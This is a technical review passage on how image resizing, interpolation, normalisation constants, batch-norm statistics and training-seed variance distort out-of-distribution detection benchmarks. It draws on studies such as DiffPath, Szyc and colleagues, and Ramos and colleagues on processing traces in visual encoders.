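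The developers of AMP ran the comparison and had an interest in the result. They ran Gram without a normalisation step that uses validation data, and they report no repeated training runs. But their interest in AMP can't explain why Gram did so much worse on smoothed copies of the same photographs.

### What Gram may have been detecting

The same paper's results on other test sets suggest that Gram relies on fine image detail. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Gram beat AMP on all three of ODIN's shrunken sets (LSUN, TinyImageNet and iSUN), but AMP beat Gram on both cropped sets. On CIFAR-100, whose images were processed in much the same way as CIFAR-10's, Gram scored 83.6%, the lowest of the four detectors tested and below even top probability (86.4%).

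Resizing noise would explain this pattern, since only the shrunken sets contain it. But Gram also reached 99.0% on SVHN, so it must respond to other differences too, perhaps the large plain areas in pictures of house numbers. A detector that reacts to texture in general would behave the same way without depending specifically on aliasing.

The resize can also change which test set appears further from the training data. With Gram, LSUN was slightly easier to detect than SVHN when resized by nearest-neighbour (99.2% against 99.0%), but much harder when resized bilinearly (90.7%). The order also reversed for AMP, which scored 98.1% on SVHN. With top probability, LSUN remained easier to detect under every resizing rule. Wang and colleagues, who shrank their test images with Lanczos, also found LSUN and TinyImageNet harder to detect than SVHN and Textures, which they attribute to the greater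 complexity of the scenes. Someone using ODIN's shrunken files could have missed that difference.

### Matched processing in DiffPath

The Pillow experiment changes how the OOD images are shrunk. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) examined a mismatch that arises when software enlarges one set of images and shrinks the other.

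The detector DiffPath uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in steps. DiffPath runs this process backwards, from an image to noise, and computes six numbers that describe how fast the path changes and how it curves. It learns which values are common among the in-distribution (ID) training images and flags images with unusual ones. DiffPath uses the same diffusion model, trained on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, for every ID set.

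The software has to enlarge CIFAR-10's 32×32 images, which blurs them, and shrink the larger CelebA portraits, which stay sharp. DiffPath separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.9%, but it could have done so from blur alone.

Heng and colleagues therefore matched the processing of the two sets:

1. Compare the original sizes. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, at 32×32.
2. Shrink the CelebA portraits to 32×32 and leave the CIFAR-10 images alone.
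3. Enlarge both sets from 32×32 to 64×64.
4. Run the detector on both sets as before.

The AUROC fell to 50.2%, which is chance. The table shows every pair whose result changed.

| ID set | OOD set | Unmatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 100% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | Textures | 100% | 96.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 80.7% |
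| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 100% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | Textures | 98.1% | 96.4% |

Matching the resizing lowered the average score over all twelve pairs from 94.2% to 85.0%. This understates the effect, because four of the pairs combine datasets that are both 32×32 and so didn't change. In the seven pairs where the unmatched procedure enlarged only one set, the average fell from 99.9% to 84.4%. Matching also revealed differences between these seven pairs, whose scores had all been between 99.8% and 100% but now ranged from 50.2% to 98.1%.

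Matching means both sets of images are enlarged in the same way, but their earlier processing still differs. The tester shrinks the portraits to 32×32, whereas the CIFAR-10 images were shrunk years earlier with other software. If the tester shrinks the portraits without smoothing, they will contain aliasing that the CIFAR-10 images may not have.

The choice of resize also affects how DiffPath compares with rival methods. MSMA, which needs a separate diffusion model for each ID set, averaged 94.5% on the same pairs, and LMD, which tests how well a diffusion model fills in hidden parts of an image, averaged 86.5%. DiffPath would have been almost level with MSMA without matched resizing, but is slightly behind LMD with it. Heng and colleagues used the lower, matched scores as DiffPath's main results. They report only one set of results for the rivals, so the comparison doesn't show whether matching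 would change those scores too.

### Removed blur or lost detail

Some of the 49.7-point fall in AUROC may come from lost image detail rather than from removing an artefact. Matching shrinks each portrait from 64×64 to 32×32, which reduces it from 4,096 pixels to 1,024. This removes fine detail in the hair and eyes that might have helped DiffPath detect the portraits as out-of-distribution.

Other results in the paper show that the smaller portraits can still be distinguished from CIFAR-10 images. With CelebA as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 80.7% when both sets were prepared in the same way. The 50.2% in the other direction therefore reflects a limit of this detector when CIFAR-10 is the ID set. One possible reason is that the six numbers vary widely among CIFAR-10 images and the portraits fall within their range, while many CIFAR-10 images fall outside the portraits'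 narrower range.

Heng and colleagues also ran DiffPath with diffusion models trained at 32×32, so the images did not have to be enlarged. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC on CelebA was 48.4% for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% for one trained on SVHN, but 89.7% for one trained on CelebA. So a 32×32 portrait seems to keep enough information for DiffPath to detect it with a suitable model, though traces left by shrinking may have helped. These results don't show how much the ImageNet model had relied on detail that exists only at 64×64.

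A control experiment could separate the two effects if both sets came from larger photographs. STL-10 could replace CIFAR-10, because its images are 96×96 and it shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The tester would prepare both sets in three ways. The AUROCs below are invented to show the calculation.

| Condition | STL-10 (ID) | CelebA (OOD) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sharp | Shrunk to 64×64 | Shrunk to 64×64 | 80% |
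| Mismatched | Shrunk to 32×32, then enlarged | Shrunk to 64×64 | 99% |
| Both blurred | Shrunk to 32×32, then enlarged | Shrunk to 32×32, then enlarged | 65% |

A test like DiffPath's compares only the mismatched and blurred conditions, between which AUROC falls by 34 points in the example. The sharp condition divides that fall into two parts. The mismatch raises AUROC by 99 − 80 = 19 points, and the loss of detail lowers it by 80 − 65 = 15. If the sharp and blurred conditions gave the same AUROC, lost detail would explain none of the fall. The division is only approximate when scores are near 100%, because they have little room to rise.

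A simpler check needs only ID photographs. The tester randomly splits them in half, shrinks and then enlarges the images in one half, and runs the detector on both. The content is the same on average, so an AUROC well above 50% would have to come from the processing. If it reached 99%, blur alone could explain an unmatched score like DiffPath's.

*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) uses a similar control to train a detector of AI-generated images, pairing each real image with a generated reconstruction at exactly the same resolution. An earlier detector had been trained on generated images that had only been enlarged, while many of its real images had been both enlarged and shrunk. Resizing impaired its performance on both real and generated images. Resizing affected the detector trained on matched pairs much less, and that detector performed poorly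 only when generated images were shrunk severely.

### Variation between training runs

A change of a few points between two resizing methods means little if retraining the network changes the score by as much. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate (mean 92.73%, standard deviation 0.27 points), but the AUROC of KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, on SVHN differed by 50 points between its best and worst runs.

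The table gives the range from the worst to the best run, in AUROC points. LOF compares the density of training images around an image's features with the density around its neighbours.

| Detector | Uses | Mean AUROC on SVHN | Range on SVHN | Range on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Class outputs | 85.8% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Energy | Class outputs | 84.3% | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 78.3% | 23.0 | 21.5 |
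| LOF | Features | 83.0% | 27.8 | 13.1 |
| KNN | Features | 76.8% | 50.0 | 24.1 |

Detectors that use class outputs were fairly stable, but those that use features were not. Across the ten runs on SVHN, KNN's rank varied from first to last among seven detectors. Szyc and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to learn the boundaries between classes, whereas a feature-based detector has to model where the training images lie in feature space. Their ResNet represents each image with about 2,000 numbers, and 5,000 images per class are too few to model that distribution reliably.

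The choice of test images mattered much less. Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images and scored them with the same trained networks. Each detector's AUROC varied by at most 1.5 points, and the rankings barely changed.

Some of the effects of resizing on LSUN are no larger than the differences between training runs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, bilinear resizing raised top probability's FPR95 by 6.3 points, while the same measure varied by 7.5 points across Szyc and colleagues' ten runs on SVHN. Resizing raised Gram's FPR95 by 44.4 points. Szyc and colleagues didn't test Gram, but the FPR95 of their feature-based detectors varied by 28 to 50 points.

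These comparisons exaggerate the role of training noise, because a tester doesn't have to retrain a network to change the resize. If one network scores both versions of the photographs, an unusually good or bad training run will usually affect both scores. Suppose each score has a standard deviation σ across training runs, and the two scores have a correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their difference is

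σ√(2(1 − ρ))

For Mahalanobis on SVHN, σ is 6.3 points. Scores from two unrelated networks would have a correlation of ρ = 0, and their difference would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. If the same network scores both resized versions of the test set and ρ is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 2.8 points. The 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured this correlation for different resizing methods.

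Gram's fall on LSUN is therefore probably a real effect of the resize for the network the researchers used, though another ResNet-34 might show a larger or smaller fall. The comparison with AMP is less certain, because AMP needs a specially trained network that accepts two images at once. Gram's 0.8-point lead under nearest-neighbour could easily be training noise. AMP's 6.7-point lead under bilinear is less likely to be noise, but confirming either lead would take repeated runs.

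### Whether resizing changes the order of detectors

In the LSUN results, resizing shifts some detectors' scores more than others, so a badly resized test set can rank detectors wrongly as well as exaggerate the shift. On each ID set, three of the six pairs formed by the four detectors change order between nearest-neighbour and bilinear. With CIFAR-10, all three involve Gram. With CIFAR-100, Gram falls behind AMP and top probability, and Energy falls behind top probability. Gram's fall behind top probability there is fragile, because the gap is only 0.6 points under bilinear and Gram moves back ahead under bicubic.

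The SCOOD experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues independently supports this. On the TinyImageNet validation images, switching to bilinear resizing moved ODIN from the best AUROC of the three detectors to the worst. The three bilinear scores are within two points of each other, so the new order could differ in another training run. But the switch affected the detectors unequally, lowering ODIN's AUROC by 9.0 points and MCD's by only 4.0.

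The choice of interpolation method can also explain disagreements between papers. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) used generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. Their detection results changed when they changed the interpolation method for CelebA, and the results with nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation matched those of different earlier papers.

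*BIAS-ID* (2026) studied a related task, detecting AI-generated images. It tested detectors on real photographs at their original size and on resized copies. Three detectors, UnivFD, DRCT and RINE, gave the originals higher scores than the resized copies, and so did worse at separating the originals from generated images. Most of the other results barely changed.

*CUPID* (2026) compares the CUPID system with a rival at checking whether a video of a particular person is a deepfake, using videos shrunk to between 90% and 10% of their original size. On the KoDF dataset, the rival did better until the videos were below 30%, where CUPID did better. On the other datasets, CUPID did better at every size. As with AMP, the developers of one of the systems ran the comparison.

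There is fairly strong evidence that switching from nearest-neighbour resizing to a smoothed filter can change the ranking of OOD detectors. There is little sign that switching between smoothed filters does so, and the few changes in ranking involve very small gaps between detectors. No other group appears to have repeated the LSUN comparison or tested several filters across several training runs. Such a test would show how often Gram falls behind the other detectors when only the resizing changes.

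## Whether normalising with the training constants is neutral

After resizing an image, test code normalises it, usually with the training constants. Unlike resizing, this step loses no information, and it preserves the difference between two datasets. But a trained network's response depends on the constants, and choosing different ones can erase a real difference between the datasets or create a false one.

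### Three choices of constants

The formula is always the same:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. Each colour channel has its own μ and σ. Testers can take these from the training data, from each dataset separately or from each image separately.

Normalising with the training constants applies the same map to every image, and x = σz + μ reverses it. Normalising each dataset with its own constants gives both datasets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes any difference between them in average brightness or contrast. Normalising each image with its own constants also removes these differences within a dataset, for example between a photograph taken at noon and one taken at dusk.

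Suppose ID pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and OOD pixels have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Under the training constants, the OOD pixels get a mean of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Let the detector's score be z itself, so that brighter pixels count as more unusual. If the values follow bell curves, the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1² + 0.4² = 1.16. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

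AUROC = Φ(0.8/√1.16) ≈ 0.77

Φ(a) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below a. The raw pixel values give the same result, because Φ(0.2/√(0.25² + 0.10²)) is also 0.77.

| Constants from | ID mean and spread | OOD mean and spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Each dataset | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Each image | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |

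All three choices preserve the pattern in an image. An image with the pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a paler one with 0.64, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76 both become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 when each is normalised with its own constants. This removes the differences in brightness and contrast but keeps the even steps between pixels. It also leaves the correlation between neighbouring pixels unchanged, so giving each image its own constants would not remove the blur or jagged detail that resizing causes.

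Normalising an image with its own constants can even amplify faint traces such as compression noise. Many of ODIN's cropped LSUN patches are nearly uniform. If a patch has a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by it multiplies every small fluctuation by 100, whereas dividing by a training constant of 0.25 multiplies it by 4. The low contrast that made the patch unusual would disappear, and any compression noise would become prominent.

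Normalising each dataset with its own constants also requires knowing which dataset an image comes from, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

### Why a reversible step can still change the result

A detector fitted after normalisation could adjust to any constants, but a trained network has fixed weights. Suppose a unit in the network responds only when z is above 1. Under the training constants, it responds to pixel values above 0.75, which include 16% of the ID pixels in the example and 31% of the OOD pixels. If the tester normalises the same OOD photographs with their own constants, the unit responds only to values above 0.8. The OOD share then falls to 16%, and the unit no longer distinguishes OOD pixels from ID pixels.

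The wrong constants can also create a shift between identical datasets. Suppose a tester normalises half of the ID images correctly and the other half with the constants 0.7 and 0.10. The second half then has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A score that rises as pixel values fall separates the halves with an AUROC of Φ(2/√7.25) ≈ 0.77, as high as the AUROC for the real difference between the ID and OOD pixels.

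### Constants in current use

Recent papers generally choose the constants to match the network. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines a standard classifier trained on the ID dataset with two classifiers based on CLIP. The standard classifier uses one set of constants for each ID dataset, and the CLIP classifiers use CLIP's constants for every dataset. The code therefore normalises each test image twice, once for each kind of network.

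*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) trains on CIFAR-10 and normalises every OOD set with the CIFAR-10 constants. The table gives the red-channel constants for both papers and the values of black and white pixels after normalisation. PatternNet contains satellite photographs, and DTD is the dataset that other benchmarks call Textures.

| Constants for | Mean | Standard deviation | Black becomes | White becomes |
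|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Ray) | 0.491 | 0.202 | −2.43 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | 0.268 | −1.90 | 1.84 |
| ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| PatternNet and DTD | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.481 | 0.269 | −1.79 | 1.93 |

The constants for PatternNet and DTD, a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, can't be measured statistics, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe their constants as specific to each dataset. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 only if half are pure black and half pure white. These constants just rescale the values to run from −1 to 1, which does no harm if the network trains with them from the start. Some of the classifiers, however, start with weights pretrained on ImageNet, whose usual constants produce a range more than twice as wide. Further training on PatternNet or DTD has to make up for the change of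 scale.

The constants therefore need to match those used to fit the network's weights, even if they don't describe the ID dataset. For CIFAR-100 images in CLIP, using CLIP's constants instead of the dataset's own makes little difference, since they give the images' red channel a mean of about 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 1.00.

Ray explains that shared constants put ID and OOD features on a comparable scale, which is critical for detectors that measure distances. The features are comparable in that they have the same units, but their values can still have very different ranges. For example, one of the OOD sets is random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, clipped between 0 and 1. Clipping reduces the standard deviation to about 0.36, and normalising with CIFAR-10's constants raises it to about 1.8, compared with roughly 1 for ordinary training images. The shared constants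 therefore preserve a real difference. If the noise were normalised with its own constants, its standard deviation would be 1, and a detector would have to recognise it by its lack of structure.

### Densities change with the units

Constants need particular care with models that estimate a probability density. Normalisation compresses a range of pixel values of width w into a range of width w/σ if σ is greater than 1, and stretches it if σ is smaller. The same probability has to fit into the new range, so the density of a single value becomes

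p(z) = p(x) · σ

Multiplying the density by σ for each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image and taking logarithms gives

log p(z) = log p(x) + 3,072 · log σ

When both datasets use the same constants, the last term is the same for every image and cannot change their order. If σ is 0.25 for one dataset and 0.10 for the other, the terms differ by 3,072 × log(0.25/0.10) ≈ 2,815 nats (units of natural-log probability).

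Suppose each dataset is normalised with its own constants, the values are independent, and the model is a standard normal distribution for each value. The two datasets then have the same average log-density, and the ID images' log-densities have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. If the tester converts the densities back to pixel units, the OOD images' average log-density becomes 2,815 nats higher than the ID images', only because the OOD images have less contrast. That gap is about 72 times the standard deviation.

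Shared constants avoid this error but do not make density a reliable score. As with the low-variance LSUN patches, the OOD values have a higher density because their spread is narrow. With the training constants, z²/2 averages 0.5 for ID values and 0.4 for OOD values, so over 3,072 values the log-density of an OOD image is on average 307 nats higher than that of an ID image. A detector that flags low-density images would therefore misrank nearly every pair of ID and OOD images.

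*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives the usual explanation for such failures. In many dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance from the point of highest density. The ID images in the example lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 units from that point, and the OOD images only about 49.6. A detector that flags unusual distances, whether too short or too long, would separate them almost perfectly. If each dataset were normalised with its own constants, both would lie at about 55.4 and the detector would be at chance.

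Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if a model matched the true density exactly. Pixel values are only one way to describe a scene. A reversible change of description keeps all the information, so they propose that it should not change which scenes count as anomalies. But it can change how scenes rank by density, because density falls wherever the new description spreads points apart.

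Normalising with one set of constants changes every density by the same factor, so it keeps the ranking, but a nonlinear transformation can change it. Suppose dark pixels around 0.1 have a density of 1 and bright pixels around 0.9 have a density of 2. Squaring every pixel value is reversible and divides the density by 2x. The dark pixels now have a density of 1/0.2 = 5 and the bright ones 2/1.8 ≈ 1.1, which reverses their order. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing just one of an image's values can produce almost any desired ranking. They point out that camera and film tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and the downsampling of datasets such as CIFAR-10 all affect density, though none of these was designed for anomaly detection.

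One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background distribution. Any reversible change to the input, such as rescaling the pixels, multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The tester must choose the background distribution, which amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed. That guess is at least explicit, whereas with a plain density score, a similar assumption is implicit in the choice of pixel scale.

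### The same choice inside the network

Many networks also normalise internally. A batch normalisation layer applies the same formula to the network's activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. During training, it takes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. At test time, it normally uses averages stored during training, just as pixel normalisation uses the training constants. A tester can replace these averages with statistics from the test batch.

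Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this replacement on ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially damaged photographs. They kept ImageNet's constants for the input pixels and changed only the internal statistics. To avoid relying on a few images, they could blend the two sources:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(test)

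Here n is the number of test images and N sets the weight of the training statistics. The variances are blended in the same way. With N = 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and 16 test images together have a weight of one half.

Their main measure is the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on each kind of damage by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. For ResNet-50, replacing the statistics lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. With only eight test images, the mCE fell to 65.0%, and with one it fell to 71.4%. All 25 standard ImageNet networks they tested improved, often by about ten points.

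Changing the normalisation statistics, while keeping the same weights and photographs, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the damaged images from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network labels about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, so the measured drop in accuracy shrank from about 37 points to about 25. Nearly a third of the original drop therefore depended on which statistics the network used. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the usual test underestimates robustness in applications where the same damage recurs, such as a medical classifier whose images all come from one new machine.

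Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, independently found much the same, with an mCE of 60.28% for ResNet-50. They also reused the statistics of the first corrupted batch for later batches, with only slightly worse results. An image's prediction therefore need not depend on the other images in its batch, as long as the stored statistics come from the same kind of shift.

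### Where test-batch statistics fail

The benefit largely disappears when the test images don't all share the same shift, or when the network has already been trained on very varied images. Lower is better for all values in the table. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects, many of which belong to ImageNet classes.

| Test set and network | Measure | Training statistics | Test-batch statistics | Source |
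|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | mCE | 76.7% | 62.2% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C with corruptions mixed, ResNet-50 | Error | 61.1% | 60.9% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | Error | 63.8% | 59.9% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ObjectNet, ResNet-50 | Error | 78.2% | 76.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 | Error | 38.0% | 41.7% | Nado and colleagues |
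| ImageNet-C, ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion images | mCE | 45.7% | 47.3% | Schneider and colleagues |

The result for mixed corruptions follows from the formula. If half of a batch is too dark and the other half is too bright by the same amount, the average brightness is unchanged, and subtracting it corrects neither half. Nado and colleagues found some benefit with up to 19 kinds of corruption in the same test, but in that test they measured calibration, which is how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration can improve even when the network makes just as many mistakes.

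On ImageNet-V2, the training statistics already fit, so replacing them with estimates from a small batch mainly adds error. The same may be true after pretraining on a huge collection, because the stored statistics already reflect many kinds of image. Nado and colleagues also saw worse results with Noisy Student, a network whose pretraining included 300 million extra images. Replacing the statistics also can't help a network that relies on the wrong features. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, Schneider and colleagues still measured an error above 99%.

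These experiments measure how well the network classifies familiar objects. Replacing the training statistics with test statistics makes the network more accurate, but it removes a difference that someone trying to detect a shift may need, so later layers receive less evidence of the change. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between the training and test statistics, averaged over the network's layers, correlated well with classification error. Within a single kind of corruption, this distance could predict accuracy to within about one or two percentage points.

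The choice also exists only in some networks. Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input separately, so they have no stored training averages to replace.

### When removing a difference helps detection

In the pixel example, separate constants lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.50. Inside a network, they could instead make OOD images easier to detect. In *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), OOD images produced abnormally high activations when the network used the batch statistics stored from training, and this led to overconfident predictions. When the network used the OOD images' own batch statistics, the activations had a nearly constant mean and standard deviation, which removes one cause of the overconfidence.

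Whether detection gets better or worse depends on how the detector scores the difference. If the score in the pixel example treated bright pixels as familiar, its AUROC under the training constants would be 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. Separate constants would raise it to 0.50 by removing the misleading signal. Any further improvement would have to come from other differences between the images. A confidence-based detector has a similar problem when a shift increases the network's confidence.

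*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) provides indirect support. Its method leaves the statistics unchanged and caps activations at the 90th percentile of ID activations. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this cut the Energy detector's average FPR95 across four OOD sets from 58.4% to 31.4%, while classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. High activations had evidently caused the detector to miss many OOD images, but the result doesn't show how many of those activations came from mismatched statistics.

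Capping is also practical, whereas the other experiment needs a batch made up entirely of OOD images, which *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* calls a strong and impractical assumption. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, instead used the effect of images in a batch on one another to detect OOD data. They applied this method to generative models, whose densities for individual images had failed to identify OOD data, and report more robust detection.

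Normalising each image separately has similarly mixed effects when applied to the network's features. *T2FNorm* (2023) scales every image's feature vector to the same length during training but not when scoring. Scaling during scoring as well raised the mean FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 19.7% to 48.66%, because it removed differences in length that had helped to distinguish OOD images.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that feature length, which was useful evidence for another detector, caused errors in the Mahalanobis detector, with ImageNet as ID data and NINCO as OOD data. OOD images with short feature vectors could be mistaken for ID images, and when the researchers halved the length of the OOD features, the detector accepted every OOD image. Giving all features the same length removed this weakness and improved detection for most networks, though some that already worked well did not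 need it.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments isolates the constants used to normalise the input pixels. The batch normalisation studies change statistics throughout the network, and *T2FNorm* and *Mahalanobis++* change its final features. No published OOD test seems to vary only the input constants, so the size of their effect on real detectors is unknown.

Such a test would take little compute. The tester could keep one trained network and one set of resized images, and score the OOD images under the training constants, the OOD set's own constants and constants computed for each image. As a control, the tester could apply the same changes to half of the ID images. Any separation between the two halves would come from the constants alone.

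The question matters most for medical scans. MRI scanners record brightness in arbitrary units, so a mean and standard deviation computed on the training set may have little meaning for scans from another machine. Normalising each scan with its own mean and standard deviation is a sensible way to make scans comparable. If a new scanner multiplies every value by 1.2, per-scan normalisation removes the difference completely, but a change in noise, or in the contrast between two kinds of tissue, would partly remain.

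OpenMIBOOD z-normalises brain scans but uses fixed constants for tissue and surgical images. Because the two approaches are used on different kinds of image, its results can't separate the effect of the constants from that of the medical task. For example, MDSEns detected a new tissue scanner almost perfectly under fixed constants. The same tissue images would have to be scored again with their own constants to show how much of that success depended on overall brightness and contrast.

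## Whether large pretrained models still respond to processing history

Much of the evidence on resizing comes from networks trained on 32×32 images, but many current detectors use a pretrained encoder. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Developers usually train it on a very large image collection at 224×224 pixels or more. Such a collection contains photographs that phones, websites and editing programs have resized and compressed in every common way, so the encoder might have learned to ignore these differences. If so, preparing ID and OOD images differently would hardly affect a detector that uses only the encoder's features.

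Training does not guarantee that an encoder discards information about processing history. It rewards the encoder for keeping information that helps with the training task, but may not penalise it for keeping other information.

### Reading an image's history from its features

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of processing in the features of 47 encoders, whose weights they left unchanged. Of these, 24 were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text. Another 12 were self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels, and 11 were classifiers trained on ImageNet.

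They processed each training image in one randomly chosen way and fitted a linear classifier to predict which way from the image's features. They processed each test image in every possible way, so its content could not reveal which one had been used.

| Processing | Options | Chance | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Three quality levels, each with full or reduced colour detail | 16.7% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
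| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Resizing | Original, half or double size | 33.3% | Above 80% for the best vision-language encoders |
| Interpolation | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25.0% | Hardest to predict, but well above chance for the best encoders |

The traces of this processing survived each encoder's own resizing, cropping and normalisation, even though many of the changes are too subtle for people to notice. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing, while some ImageNet classifiers, mostly ConvNeXt models, retained almost as much as the vision-language encoders.

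The interpolation test was milder than the resizing in ODIN's files, because it changed each side of an image by at most 20% and did not include nearest-neighbour interpolation. The low accuracy on interpolation therefore doesn't show that encoders would fail to capture the jagged detail in the shrunken LSUN photographs.

Ramos and colleagues also tested for traces of the camera, using photographs from Flickr. They masked the central 95% of each picture because people photograph different things with different cameras, so the content could reveal the camera. Every vision-language encoder identified the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11.1% by chance for nine manufacturers. These traces are weaker than those of processing, but they come from real differences between cameras, which some researchers want a shift measurement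 to include.

### Effects on labels and on distances

A processing trace in the features matters only if it changes a result. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues varied the processing of the training images and labelled each image by its nearest neighbours in feature space.

Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the training images were processed differently from the test image than when all were processed the same way. Processing had a much larger effect when it varied with class. If only images of other classes shared the test image's processing, they could become its nearest neighbours and produce the wrong label. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Vision-language encoders were again the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

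Differences in processing may still cause errors in an OOD detector, even though the loss in the ordinary case is small. A detector such as KNN compares a distance with a fixed threshold, whereas a classifier compares distances with one another. In the invented example below, a difference in processing adds 0.25 to the distance between two images. The test image shows a dog, and the detector flags it if its nearest training image is more than 0.45 away.

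| Training images with different processing | Nearest dog | Nearest cat | Label | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | Dog | Accepts |
| All | 0.55 | 0.75 | Dog | Flags |
| Dogs only | 0.55 | 0.50 | Cat | Flags |

In the second row, the classifier is correct, but the detector flags a familiar dog as OOD. This is usually what happens in an OOD test with mismatched processing, except that only the OOD images are processed differently, so the extra distance raises the AUROC.

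A camera can have a similar effect on distances. Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used one photograph from a pair to search for the other among pictures of other scenes. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the pictures of other scenes came from a different type of camera than the search image, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Since both photographs in a pair show the same scene, a difference in subject cannot explain the drop.

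### Why some encoders retain less

Self-supervised training usually alters images heavily, for example by changing their colours or blurring them, and rewards the encoder for giving the altered versions similar features, whereas vision-language training typically does neither. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference, so they trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. With these alterations, a classifier was much less accurate at identifying the processing from the features, and processing had less effect on labels. The alterations also weakened traces of the camera, but less consistently.

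The size of the training set matters less than one might hope. CLIP was trained on far more images than an ImageNet-1k classifier, yet it retains more information about how images were processed than many such classifiers do. How heavily images are altered during training probably does not fully explain this difference. SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, retains less information about JPEG compression, even though its training images are not heavily altered. Ramos and colleagues could not identify the cause with certainty, partly because developers often keep their training data and methods private.

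### Small images in large encoders

Even an encoder unaffected by moderate resizing may be affected by the extreme resizing that OOD tests on datasets of small images require. Software has to enlarge a CIFAR image sevenfold to reach 224×224, but it shrinks a 448×448 photograph by half. Many encoders, including the DINOv3 models, then divide the resized image into squares of 16×16 pixels. Each square covers roughly five original pixels of the CIFAR image (about 2.3 per side) and 1,024 of the photograph (32 per side), so the CIFAR square can contain little more than a smooth patch of colour.

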